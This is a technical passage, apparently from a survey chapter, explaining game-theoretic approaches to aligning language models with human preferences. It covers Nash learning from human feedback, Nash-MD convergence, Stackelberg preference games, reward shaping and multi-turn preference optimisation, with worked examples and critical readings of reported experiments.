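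If only 30% of those users actually say so, the assistant is wrong about 41% of plain requests, and asking the same question would gain 0.41. But the assistant never asks, so it never gets the answers that would reveal the mistake. It could still discover the mistake if users correct its responses.

Assuming that users act rationally might avoid this. Laidlaw and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing simulated builders with people. The prediction error in this table measures how poorly each model predicted the actions of people building alone.

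| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to build as well as possible (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The nearly optimal builder was a poor model of people. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes built up and it fell behind. Imitation with some planning matched people's overall progress much better, and also seemed to produce the best assistants across the different simulated users. Laidlaw and colleagues needed only 18 recorded sessions from five people to make these models, but conversation is much more varied than placing blocks.

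So users in an assistance game need not be rational, but the user model must be close enough to how people really behave, as with any simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested one kind of error by having the simulated user brush off 20% of the assistant's questions, a behavior REVOIR didn't account for. REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when its first answer was final. This is a fairly mild test, because a user who replies "just go with your best guess" withholds information but doesn't mislead the assistant. A user who leaves out something the assistant expects them to mention can do more harm.

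### Goals that users have not yet formed

Assistance games also assume that the user knows the goal from the start. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews earlier research in which users struggled to state their goals precisely and worked them out while talking to the model. If someone asks for help with a speech and has no idea what tone they want, they may put effort into answering a question about tone without giving the assistant any information.

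*DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a user who starts with a vague intent and can make it more specific only when the assistant's reply brings up a suitable possibility. In its example, a user wants something about a pet and would like a cat, but hasn't thought of cats yet. Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help, but a reply that mentions a cat lets the user recognise what they want.

An assistance game can represent this if the user already has the preference for cats. The goal stays fixed, and the user policy has to allow for users recognising some things before they can ask for them. Showing two short samples may then have a higher value of information than any question, so the assistant has a reason to offer several answers even when it could ask.

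The assistant's task is harder if the samples it shows create the user's preference. A user who would have been equally happy with a formal or a funny speech may come to want whichever one the assistant shows first. In that case the user has no goal *g* at the start for the assistant to infer, and the assistant's replies partly affect what counts as success.

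## Preference learning as a game between two policies

An assistance game needs a score for how well each outcome serves the user's goal, and for most conversations nobody has one. Developers usually have people's choices between two replies to the same prompt, which are easier to collect. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses these choices as the payoffs of a game.

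The players are now two policies, π and π′. Each writes a reply to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its reply. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum, and the standard results about zero-sum games apply. People only supply the prompts and judgements, so an equilibrium means that no rival policy would win more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy.

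### Why one score per reply may not be enough

Reward models in RLHF usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every reply *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes that

*P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) = exp(*r*(*y*)) / [exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*y*′))],

where *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) is the probability that a person prefers *y* to *y*′. Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning.

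Suppose people compare three replies, with these invented results. Each cell is the probability that the reply on the left wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Here A beats B with odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 1.5 to 1, so A should beat C with odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but it wins only 30% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

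A developer can still fit scores to the data. If people compare all pairs equally often, A gets the highest score because it has the best average record. A model that maximises the score then always writes A, and loses to C 70% of the time. If most of the comparisons had been between A and C, C would have come first. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores can depend in this way on which replies people compared. They instead train a preference model, which takes both replies as input and estimates *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) directly. With unlimited data, its estimates would not depend on the mix of comparisons, though in practice they are more accurate where data is plentiful.

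Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example from voting theory. A third of people rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The cycle in the table is too strong to arise this way. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three winning comparisons, so if every judge were consistent, the three probabilities would add up to at most 2. They add up to 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because they notice accuracy in one pair and length in another.

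Liu and colleagues prove that scores can match every majority choice if and only if those choices contain no cycle, whatever formula connects the scores to the probabilities. With three replies, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of replies grows.

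That theorem shows that a small panel judging many replies will almost surely contradict itself, which is a problem for noisy data, but it doesn't show that the public has cyclic preferences. It assumes that the raters' rankings are drawn at random from a model in which each reply has a weight and replies with larger weights tend to rank higher. In that model, the chance that a random person prefers one reply to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. For any fixed list of replies with unequal weights, the cycles therefore disappear as the number of raters grows.

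Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, people can prefer the policy with the lower average score, as Munos and colleagues also note. Suppose one policy always writes a reply that scores 1, while another writes a reply that scores 10 in 40% of cases and −1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 3.4, but people prefer its reply only 47% of the time. This matters when training can't remove the bad replies.

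### A mixture that no reply beats

In the three-reply example, any single reply loses to one of the others, so the equilibrium has to be a mixture. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of writing A, B and C. Against the mixture, A gains 0.4 above an even chance when it meets B and loses 0.2 when it meets C, so it breaks even if 0.4*b* = 0.2*c*. B breaks even if 0.4*a* = 0.1*c*. The weights must therefore be 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. C then wins

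0.7 × 1/7 + 0.4 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 0.5.

Every reply wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so no policy can beat it more than half the time. Each reply's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A has the largest winning margin but appears least often, because a rival that writes C can easily beat a model that writes A.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Cai and colleagues define it as

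DualGap(π) = max *J*(π₁, π) − min *J*(π, π₂),

where *J* is the first policy's payoff and the maximum and minimum run over all possible rivals. If the best rival wins with probability *w*, the gap is *w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1. It is 0.4 for a model that always writes A, 0.2 for one that always writes C, 0.13 for one that writes all three equally often, and 0 at the equilibrium.

Cai and colleagues call a small gap a formal certificate of approximate alignment. Nobody can check every rival to a language model, and training one rival gives only a lower bound on the gap, since a better one may exist. The certificate also depends on the quality of the judgements behind *J*, because a reply that judges wrongly prefer to every alternative has a gap of zero.

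### Staying close to the reference policy

A preference model is most reliable on replies like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first player's payoff becomes

*P*(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the size of the charge. One player's charge is the other's gain, so the payoffs still add up to 1.

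Against a given rival, the best reply is now

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*P*(*y* ≻ π′)/τ),

where *P*(*y* ≻ π′) is the probability that *y* beats a reply from π′. In other words, start with the reference probabilities and raise those of replies that tend to beat the rival. There is exactly one such policy for each rival, because the charge makes the payoff strictly concave.

It follows that the game has only one equilibrium. If there were two, the players could combine strategies from both, as in any zero-sum game, so the first player would have two different best replies to the same rival. Swapping the players also leaves the game unchanged, so the single equilibrium must give both of them the same policy π\*, which satisfies

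π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*P*(*y* ≻ π\*)/τ).

Developers therefore need to train only one model. The table shows this equilibrium for the three replies when the reference policy produces each equally often.

| τ | A | B | C | Win rate of the best rival, ignoring charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 53.7% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 27% | 58% | 50.4% |
| Approaching 0 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 50% |

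A strong charge keeps the model close to the reference but leaves it easier to beat.

### The Nash-MD update

Self-play can circle an equilibrium without settling, as in matching pennies. The Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues avoids this by having the current policy πₜ play against a blend of itself and the reference. MD stands for mirror descent, a standard method that improves a policy in steps while charging for large changes. Each round has two parts:

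π̃ₜ(*y*) ∝ πₜ(*y*)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(*y*)^(ητ),

πₜ₊₁(*y*) ∝ π̃ₜ(*y*) · exp(η · *P*(*y* ≻ π̃ₜ)),

where η is the step size. The blend pulls the policy back towards the reference, and the exponential then favours replies that beat the blend.

In the example with τ = 0.1, the recommended step sizes make the reference the first rival. A does best against the reference, so A's share rises from 33% to 52%. C does well against a model that often writes A, so C's share rises to 49% in the next round.

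Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\*, πₜ) + 2η².

With a step size of 2/(τ(*t* + 2)) in round *t*, the distance after *T* rounds is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)). This is last-iterate convergence, so the bound applies to the latest model itself.

The bound falls slowly when the penalty τ is small. It guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds when τ = 0.1 and 8 million when τ = 0.01, although actual convergence may be faster. The step size η also has to shrink. If it stays fixed, the inequality guarantees only a distance of about 2η/τ, because the policy keeps adjusting to the blend rather than to itself.

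### From the theorem to a language model

The theorem assumes that the program can update the probability of every possible reply exactly. For language models, Munos and colleagues replace this with sampling. The model writes *y*, the blend writes *y*′, and the program changes the log-probability of *y* in proportion to

*P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) − ½ − τ log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)).

β, the reference's share of the blend, is now a fixed setting, separate from the step size. The theorem does not cover this change or the errors of a neural network trained on samples.

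Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The version with β = 0.125 beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons and a self-play model (β = 0) in 59.2%. But with β at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, the win rates against RLHF were 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1%. This unevenness suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results. Munos and colleagues say the experiment shows how to implement the method, not that it is superior, because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model and they did not tune the settings for each one.

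With β = 1, the model trains only against the reference, yet it won 94.3% of its comparisons with the reference, while versions with smaller β won 96.5% to 98.9%. The penalty for moving away from the reference may explain part of the difference. It discourages a model from moving further just to win more often, and the other versions may have moved further to beat their stronger opponents. Imperfect training, or disagreement between PaLM 2 and the preference model used in training, could also have contributed.

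Cai and colleagues sort other methods by their theoretical guarantees. IPO, an earlier method, learns from preferences without a reward model but trains the policy against a fixed opponent.

| Method | Opponent in training | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | A fixed distribution of replies | A best reply to that opponent, which a stronger rival may beat |
| SPO, SPPO | The model itself | The average of all policies so far |
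| Nash-MD | A blend of the model and the reference | The latest policy |
| INPO, COMAL | The model itself | The latest policy |

According to Cai and colleagues, methods whose theory covers only the average of the policies produced during training, such as SPO and SPPO, often replace explicit estimates of win rates with simpler regression targets, which makes training easier but adds a source of error. The stronger guarantees for INPO and COMAL still concern the payoffs of an idealised game, so they don't rule out a bad result from a faulty preference model.

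Preference models can also break the symmetry the theory relies on. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that several preference models used in practice do not ensure that *P*(*y* ≻ *y*′) and *P*(*y*′ ≻ *y*) add up to 1. For example, a model might favour whichever reply comes first. Developers can restore the symmetry by running the model on both orders and averaging the results, but this doubles the number of calls to the model.

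### When one policy sees the other's reply

In the games above, the policies write their replies without seeing each other's. In a Stackelberg version, the follower reads the leader's reply before writing its own. The follower can then answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader wins 30% of the time with A, 10% with B and 40% with C, so it should always write C. Mixing replies no longer helps, because the follower sees which one the leader drew. Training this way produces a follower that has learned to improve on a given draft.

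In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use this order of moves to search for the evaluator's mistakes. They train five preference models on separate parts of the data. The payoff is the variance of the five predictions about which reply is better. The follower tries to write a reply that makes the models disagree, and the leader tries to write one that leaves little room for disagreement. People can then label the comparisons with high variance, where the evaluator is more likely to be wrong.

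With a charge for leaving the reference policies, this game has a unique equilibrium with an explicit formula. If *u*(*y*, *y*′) is the variance, the follower's policy is

ω\*(*y*′ | *y*) ∝ ω_ref(*y*′ | *y*) · exp(*u*(*y*, *y*′)/τ_F),

and the leader favours replies against which this follower can achieve little. Formenti and colleagues prove that their algorithm's latest policies approach the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the distance shrinks by a fixed percentage every round. This is faster than the guarantee for Nash-MD, partly because the game is easier. Once the follower has seen *y*, its best reply doesn't depend on how often the leader writes *y*, so it faces a fixed target. The guarantee again requires a table of all replies. Neural training often became unstable until they gradually increased the follower's learning rate relative to the leader's.

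In the experiments, a language model's judgments substituted for people's true preferences. The five models' average prediction matched those judgments in 92.0% of cases where their variance was lowest and 59.4% where it was highest, so disagreement among the models is a useful sign that their prediction may be wrong. The experiments used a variance threshold that 10% of comparisons from the untrained policies exceeded, and after training 33.7% exceeded it. The share of all comparisons that exceeded the threshold and were also mistakes rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

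This is a gain per generated comparison, but human labels are usually the scarce resource. About 44% of the untrained policies' high-variance comparisons were mistakes, compared with about 30% for the trained policies, so a team with unlimited generated text would find more mistakes per label with the untrained policies. The trained policies might still find different kinds of mistakes, which would be worth the extra labels. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the mistakes improves the evaluator.

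The leader also wrote good replies. The stand-in judge preferred them to those of a model trained with Nash learning in 54.9% of comparisons, although the leader's training never rewarded it for being preferred. The models were small, and no person rated the replies.

### When the reward designer moves first

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use different players. The leader is whoever supplies the reward model and wants the user to get good replies. The follower is the language model, which maximises the supplied reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. The leader may supply a reward that differs from the user's real payoff.

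In the paper's example, a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader supplies those values as the reward, and the penalty for departing from the initial model has a strength β of 1 (not the blending share above), the model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user's average payoff is 1.23. If the leader instead supplies 0 and 3, the neutral answer rises to 69% and the payoff to 1.69, because exaggerating the difference counteracts the model's initial bias.

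A limit *B* on the reward keeps the leader from exaggerating without end. The best reward is then *B* for every reply whose value to the user is above a threshold, and 0 for every reply below it. To see why, suppose the leader slightly raises the reward for reply *y*. The user's average payoff changes in proportion to

(probability of *y*) × (value of *y* − average value of the model's replies).

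Raising the reward helps for replies that are better than average and hurts for those that are worse. The threshold is therefore the model's average value under the new reward, which is 1.69 in the example. A program can estimate this average for each prompt from a sample of replies.

With only two replies, the leader could get the same result by reducing the penalty to a third of its strength. The threshold rule differs from a weaker penalty only when there are more replies or several prompts. The rule also assumes that the user's payoff is measured correctly, whereas the penalty is partly meant to limit the damage when that measurement is wrong.

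Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the rule mainly by steering a model as it generated text, without retraining it. In one test, the average reward was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the ordinary reward and 3.33 with the shaped one. GPT-4 rated replies steered by the shaped reward at least as good as those steered by the ordinary one in 66.8% of comparisons on average. This figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also reach it if a third of the comparisons were tied. The evidence for an improvement is therefore modest.

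### What a majority can overrule

Suppose 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. In the game without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the reply the majority prefers. More generally, if one reply beats every other reply in a majority vote, it is called a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always gives that reply.

Shi and colleagues examined whether a different payoff would help. Let Ψ(*t*) be the payoff for a reply that a share *t* of people prefer. They prove that the equilibrium always selects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, exactly when Ψ(*t*) is at least Ψ(½) for every *t* above one half and less than Ψ(½) for every *t* below it. The equilibrium will therefore still select the winner when a preference model's estimates of the size of every majority are wrong, as long as each majority is on the correct side. It also means that a majority of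 51% has the same effect as one of 99%.

When there is no Condorcet winner, there is still a smallest group of replies whose members all beat every reply outside it, called the Smith set. If Ψ is continuous at one half, the equilibrium puts weight only on replies in this set exactly when Ψ also satisfies Ψ(*t*) + Ψ(1 − *t*) = 2Ψ(½), the symmetry that some preference models lack. A reply in the Smith set may still get no weight. In an example from Liu and colleagues with four replies in a cycle, the equilibrium gives a third to each of three replies and nothing to the fourth.

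One could instead train the model to write each reply in proportion to its support, so that a 51% to 49% split in preferences produces the same split in replies. Under Bradley–Terry, the model would write *y* with probability proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)). Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on the comparison between two replies can make this policy the unique equilibrium in every case. The payoff would need further information, such as the total number of possible replies, which for a language model is enormous and unknown.

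The theorem leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and that penalty can change the outcome. If the reference writes both replies equally often, the regularised equilibrium in the 51% example writes the majority's choice 52.5% of the time when τ = 0.1, 73% when τ = 0.01 and practically always when τ = 0.001. The equilibrium is exactly the proportional policy when payoffs equal the difference in Bradley–Terry scores, τ = 1 and the reference writes every reply equally often. But a real reference model writes some replies more often than others, so minority views survive only if it already expresses them.

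Votes also don't record how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank the replies A, B, C and the other three rank them C, A, B. C wins every comparison by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always writes C. A has the best average rank, and a fitted reward model would choose it. Liu and colleagues count this in favour of the game because its result follows the majority's preference. But suppose the three raters value C at 1 and A at 0.9, while the other two value A at 1 and C at 0. The average value is then 0.94 for A and only 0.6 for C. A reward model would be right to choose A here, but only by luck, since its scores come from the same votes and don't measure strength of preference either.

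### The case for the equilibrium

Defenders of the equilibrium compare it with RLHF. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people judging three replies, where each group has a strong preference about a different pair and no preference about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy produces the three replies 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. Maximising a reward model's score would produce a single reply, and a small change in the size of the groups could change which one, whereas the equilibrium policy would change only gradually.

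Liu and colleagues argue that such mixtures are the normal case. They prove that the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that under their random model the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of replies grows. Minority preferences would then survive without an added penalty or bonus. As with cycles, the proof assumes a fixed number of raters. If the list of replies is fixed instead and their weights are unequal, the same model produces a Condorcet winner once there are enough raters, and the equilibrium is that single reply.

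A mixture may also serve a smaller group better than a larger one. Suppose 45% of people rank three replies A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy produces A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The 35% group therefore gets its favourite reply 10% of the time, while the 20% group gets its favourite 30% of the time. The weights make the model hard to beat and don't directly reflect the sizes of the groups.

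There is still a good case that the equilibrium is a safer target than the highest fitted score, since no rival can reliably beat it and it does not depend on how often people compared each pair. The case that it represents people fairly is weaker. Drawing a reply at random also ignores who is reading it. One clarifying question might let the model give members of all three groups their favourite reply, but in a game over single replies, the judges would compare the unanswered question with a finished answer.

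## Preference games over whole conversations

A judge that sees only single replies cannot tell whether a clarifying question improves the rest of the conversation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) instead have the judge compare two finished conversations that began with the same prompt. They call this method multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). The players are again two versions of the model, but each now has its own conversation with a user whose policy never changes.

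### A question that loses the turn and wins the conversation

Suppose people ask a model for a running plan, and half of them have a bad knee they don't mention. The model can send its standard plan immediately, which suits only people with healthy knees, or ask about injuries and then send a plan that fits. To use invented numbers, suppose judges who see only the first reply prefer the plan to the question 80% of the time. Judges who see whole conversations prefer any suitable plan to an unsuitable one 90% of the time. When both plans are suitable, they prefer the one sent without a question 70% of the time.

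A conversation with the question therefore beats one without it with probability

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6.

Asking wins 20% of comparisons between first replies but 60% of comparisons between whole conversations. If the reference model asks 20% of the time and the penalty for deviating from it has a weight of 0.1, then at equilibrium the model asks about 1% of the time in the game over first replies and about 40% of the time in the game over conversations.

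Shani and colleagues make the same point about clarifying questions. They also mention a seller who opens with a price that seems too high, which can be part of a good plan even though it looks like a mistake on its own.

A choice between two transcripts, like a score for a whole conversation, doesn't show which message led to the choice, so the training algorithm has to infer this.

### Two conversations from one prompt

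Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws a prompt, and the current policy holds two separate conversations from it, each with up to *H* turns.
2. A preference model reads both finished conversations, *z* and *z*′, and gives the probability *P*(*z* ≻ *z*′) that the first is better.
3. The program estimates how much each message raised or lowered the chance of winning.
4. It makes the messages that raised it more likely, while keeping the policy close to a reference policy π_ref.

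The first player's payoff is

*P*(π ≻ π′) − α KL(π, π_ref) + α KL(π′, π_ref).

This is the payoff of Nash learning with conversations in place of single replies. The weight called τ there is called α here, because Shani and colleagues use τ for something else.

The divergence now compares probabilities of whole conversations, which include the user's messages. The same user policy is paired with both π and π_ref, so the user's probabilities cancel in the ratio. The divergence then equals the sum of the divergences at each of the model's turns, averaged over the transcripts that π reaches. The program can therefore apply the penalty turn by turn without computing how likely the user's messages were.

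Shani and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π\*. Unusually, their proof of uniqueness relies on the learning algorithm. They show that the algorithm's policies converge to every equilibrium of the game, and a sequence of policies can't converge to two different equilibria.

### A value that depends on two policies

A finished conversation has no return here until it has an opponent, so *Q* needs a second policy:

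*Q*^(π,π′)(*s*, *y*) = average of [*P*(*z* ≻ π′) − α · (sum of the divergences of π from π_ref, from this turn on)].

The average is over the ways the conversation can continue from *s* after message *y*, with π writing the model's later messages. *P*(*z* ≻ π′) is the probability that the finished conversation *z* is preferred to one produced by π′.

In the running-plan example, suppose both players use the reference policy, so that the penalty is zero.

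| How the conversation ends | Share of conversations | Chance of beating another conversation from the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable plan at once | 40% | 0.70 |
| Unsuitable plan at once | 40% | 0.26 |
| Suitable plan after a question | 20% | 0.58 |

Sending the plan leads to each of the first two endings half the time, so its *Q* is 0.48. Asking the question has a *Q* of 0.58. The question is credited with the extra 0.1 even though no judge rated it separately.

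The opponent's conversation starts from the original prompt, not from *s*. This matters when preferences form cycles. In the earlier example of three replies, A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 60% and C beat A 70%. Suppose these are endings of conversations, and at some point only A and B are still possible. If most of the opponent's conversations end in C, the model should steer towards B, which beats C 60% of the time, while A beats it only 30%. Comparing A and B directly would favour A instead.

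The policy then changes in every state by the rule

πₜ₊₁(*y* | *s*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *s*)^(αη) · πₜ(*y* | *s*)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · *Q*(*s*, *y*)),

where both policies in *Q* are the current one, πₜ, and η is the step size. This is mirror descent, as in Nash-MD, with *Q* in place of a single reply's chance of winning. In the example, with α = 0.1 and the step sizes from the theorem, asking rises from 20% to 33% in the first round and 37% in the second, on its way to 40%.

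In a variant called MTPO-τ, the blend of the current and reference policies plays against itself, which makes the variant a direct extension of Nash-MD. Shani and colleagues also describe a multi-turn version of RLHF. It uses the same update but scores the finished conversation with a fixed reward model instead of *P*(*z* ≻ π′), which changes during training because MTPO's opponent improves along with the model.

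### From single turns to the whole conversation

The proof has to show that these separate changes in each state bring the whole policy closer to π\*. In any one state, the usual analysis of mirror descent bounds the new distance from π\* by the sum of (1 − ηα) times the old distance, an error proportional to η², and η times the local advantage of πₜ over π\*, after penalties.

The third term is awkward because it can be positive. In some states, the current policy's messages may do better than the equilibrium policy's, at least against the current opponent, and the update may then move away from π\*.

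To deal with this, Shani and colleagues weight each state by how often π\* reaches it and add up the local advantages. Replacing one policy with another a turn at a time changes the payoff a little at each turn, and these changes add up to the difference between the two policies' payoffs. The sum is therefore

(payoff of πₜ against πₜ) − (payoff of π\* against πₜ).

The first payoff is ½ because a policy ties with itself. The second is at least ½ because no rival can beat the equilibrium policy. So the sum is never positive, even if some of its parts are, and it can only help. The result is

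KL(π\*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηα) · KL(π\*, πₜ) + 8η²*H* · *Q*_max²,

where *Q*_max is a bound on the size of the *Q*-values. With a step size of 2/(α(*t* + 2)), it follows that at every iteration *t*

KL(π\*, πₜ) ≤ 32*H* · *Q*_max² / (α²(*t* + 1)).

This is last-iterate convergence, as for Nash-MD.

### How large the bound is

For a conversation of ten turns with α = 0.1 and *Q*_max = 1, the bound is 32,000/(*t* + 1), which falls to 0.01 after about 3.2 million rounds. By a standard inequality, the probability of any set of conversations under the policy is then within about 7 percentage points of its probability under the equilibrium.

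The bound gives no information until about round 6,400, when it drops below 5. Training starts at the reference policy, whose divergence from π\* is already at most 1/(2α), or 5 in this example. The equilibrium policy can at best win every comparison with the reference, which is worth ½ more than a tie, so its penalty for diverging from the reference can't exceed ½.

*Q*_max = 1 is also optimistic. The *Q*-values include the penalties, and the penalty for a message can be very large if the reference almost never writes it. Let μ be the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any message. Shani and colleagues prove a more direct form of the bound,

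KL(π\*, πₜ) ≤ 32*H*/(*t* + 1) · max{1/α², *H*² · (log μ)²}.

A language model gives almost any string a nonzero probability. If the rarest message is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a million, μ is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ and the bound becomes about 61 billion/(*t* + 1), nearly two million times larger than before. (Putting the main theorem's limit on *Q*_max into the earlier formula would make the bound another 16 times larger.) The second term in the maximum is now the larger one, so raising α no longer improves the bound, and doubling the number of turns makes it eight times larger.

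One could instead treat every token as a turn, which Shani and colleagues' framework allows. The rarest action then has a probability of one in a million, but ten such messages contain 1,000 tokens, and the bound rises to about 6 trillion/(*t* + 1).

Actual convergence may be much faster, since the proof assumes the worst case at every step, but the theorem doesn't justify expecting a good result from a realistic amount of training. Shani and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and tried values of α from 0.0025 to 0.1. With *Q*_max = 1 and ten turns, the bound on the divergence after 50,000 rounds is 0.64 at the largest α. At the smallest it is about 1,000, even though the divergence there can never exceed 200. These bounds are also optimistic for real training, because a round in the theorem updates every possible transcript exactly, while a training step uses a few samples.

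### A teacher and a student

For the main experiment, Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote conversations between a teacher and a student about topics such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities or lectures, and might become anxious or rude if taught differently. The teacher did not know the student's preference at the start and had to discover it as part of the task.

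They then fine-tuned one small T5 model on the teacher's side and another on the student's side. T5 is an older family of language models, and they used sizes with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The student model served as the fixed user. Gemini Ultra compared pairs of lessons, and smaller models learned to predict its choices.

The table includes two kinds of single-turn methods. In one, the judge compared two replies by their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. In the other, the program continued the lesson from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the finished lessons. A smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the final results.

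| Training method | Wins against the fine-tuned starting model | Wins against multi-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, replies judged by likely effect | 83.6% | 39.9% |
| Nash-MD, replies judged by likely effect | 65.3% | 32.8% |
| RLHF, replies played to the end | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Nash-MD, replies played to the end | 67.6% | 45.0% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | – |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 56.7% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 58.8% |

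All three conversation-level methods beat all four single-turn ones on average, although multi-turn RLHF's lead over the last Nash-MD version was smaller than the variation between training runs. Shani and colleagues suggest several reasons why the single-turn methods did worse. A reply's effect on a whole lesson is hard to predict. Continuing the conversation to its end after each reply helps, but the resulting data goes out of date as the policy changes. (REFUEL avoids this by generating new conversations every round.) Two replies to the same transcript also share a history, so comparing them can't show whether a different opening would have been better.

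Single-turn Nash-MD did worse than single-turn RLHF, which suggests that seeking an equilibrium is risky when the judgements are poor. Shani and colleagues think Nash-MD moved the policy further from the reference policy to fit an inaccurate preference model than RLHF did to fit its reward model.

MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF in 56.7% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across pairs of training runs, so this result alone is weak evidence that training with the game works better than training on a fixed reward. The evidence for MTPO-τ is stronger. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, MTPO-τ beat multi-turn RLHF in 71.2% of comparisons with the smaller model and 86.1% with the 3-billion-parameter one. But MTPO-τ has an additional setting to tune, and it is the same as MTPO when that setting is zero, so part of its lead over MTPO may come from the extra tuning.

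The size of the win therefore depends a good deal on the judge. Gemini Ultra also supplied the training preferences, so it is the right judge of whether the algorithms optimised what they were supposed to. But a win under this judge doesn't mean the lessons were better for students. The judge's instructions emphasised clarity, enthusiasm and a student who feels free to ask questions. No human users or raters took part, and nobody measured learning. In one sample lesson, the teacher wrongly names "Ottoman Russia" as one of the Central Powers in the First World War, and the student ends by saying that the topic now makes sense.

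### Selling a car

The other test, Car Dealer, has an explicit reward based on the sale price. One T5 model plays a dealer who tries to sell a car for as much as possible to a customer played by another T5 model. The explicit reward makes it possible to check how much the algorithm loses by seeing only which of two conversations was better, not the price. The table shows the average reward.

| Feedback | Training on rewards | MTPO |
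|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the actual price | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Predicted by a model trained on preferences | 53.2 | 58.6 |

With accurate feedback, MTPO came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, though the difference is larger than the confidence intervals of 0.2 to 0.3. With learned feedback, it did clearly better than RLHF. This is surprising because the preferences in this test came from the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model had the correct form. Shani and colleagues suggest that preference models may generalise better. MTPO also did better with learned feedback than with accurate feedback, which the theory doesn't predict, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence.

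The payoff doesn't include the customer's interests. When MTPO scores higher here, the customer pays more. A conversation-level preference can reflect anyone's idea of a good conversation, and the theorem holds even if the user would disagree with that preference.

### A preference at every turn

*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (Wu, Viano and colleagues, 2025) instead has a judge compare the two conversations so far after each turn. A player's payoff is the sum, over all *H* turns, of the probability that the judge prefers that player's conversation. The players see only their own conversations. Wu and colleagues argue that frequent feedback helps identify which steps were wrong, and that a conversation with better early turns deserves more credit.

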